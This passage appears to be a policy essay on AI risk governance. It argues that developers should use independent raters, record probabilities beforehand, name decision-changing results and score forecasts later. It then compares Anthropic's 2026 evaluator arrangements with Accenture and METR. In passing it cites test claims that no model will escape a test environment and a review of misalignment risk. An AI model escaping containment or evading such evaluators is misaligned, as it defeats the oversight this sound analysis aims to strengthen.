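The evidence suggests what a developer would have to do for a technique to affect its decisions.

People outside the company would have to supply some of the ratings. Their pay should not depend on the answer, and ideally some should have refused to work in the industry, since an outsider who shares the staff's assumptions will repeat the staff's errors. Nemeth's experiments also support using sincere critics rather than colleagues whom a manager has told to object.

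Each rater would have to write down their judgment separately, before seeing the test results and before anyone drafts the report. The judgment would be a probability, such as a 45% chance that AI has at least doubled the pace of research. Ten such probabilities would have shown readers of the August report how near the company thought it was to the threshold, which they couldn't tell from "not yet by a factor of 2".

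The company would also have to name in advance a result that would change its decision. The head of Israel's devil's-advocate unit warned his superiors repeatedly before October 2023, but nobody had agreed how they would respond to such a warning. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. Mowshowitz also expects that a developer would change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would restrain a model that was plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. Outsiders can infer little about what a developer will do from a threshold applied with so much discretion.

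Finally, somebody would have to score the judgments later. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but a risk report contains many claims that events can test within a year, such as "no model will reach an outside system from a test environment". Suppose a company makes 20 such claims in each of four reports and gives each a 95% probability. About four of the 80 should fail. If the claims are independent and the probabilities are accurate, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that 12 or more will fail. A company that sees 12 failures has therefore learned that its "95%" is too high. Its estimates of catastrophe may or may not be overconfident to the same degree.

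An outsider can look for signs that the procedure has become a ritual by counting how often it changed a decision or rating. If a useful check should change one in ten, 30 uses in a row without a change would happen only about 4% of the time. A company could publish that count without revealing secrets.

### The evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give evaluators similar access. Later that month the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic has since described its arrangements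 in enough detail to compare them with the four conditions.

Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, to sell Anthropic's models to businesses. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence, which the Straits Times listed in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.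 The sales partnership makes it hard for Accenture to meet the second condition.

METR comes closer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors since October. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practice. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

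| Condition | METR's embedded staff | Accenture's Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | Largely met: METR uses its own funds and publishes without approval, though Anthropic chose it | Doubtful: Anthropic pays, and the two do other business together |
| Judgments recorded beforehand | Possible, because the staff can follow a model during training, but not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms |
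| A stated result that would change the decision | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms |
| Later scoring | Possible for whatever METR publishes | Harder, with more limited rights to publish |

Even the first row has critics. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its staff may still share many of the developers' beliefs because they have spent years working on the same questions with some of the same people. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access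 to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

METR's recent work shows how much the terms of a review matter. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a short review of the August report's claims about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research went deeper, drawing on about 15 interviews and much internal data. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Other people therefore can't judge whether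 METR weighed that evidence well, which a written record was supposed to let them do.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. He added that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so their narrower redaction rules have not yet been applied to a finding as awkward.

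The company still decides whether to release a model. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Until something like that passes, a developer can meet the missing conditions by itself. Before it trains its next model, Anthropic could publish which result would make it delay a release, and the six people from METR could each write down separately how likely they think that result is.
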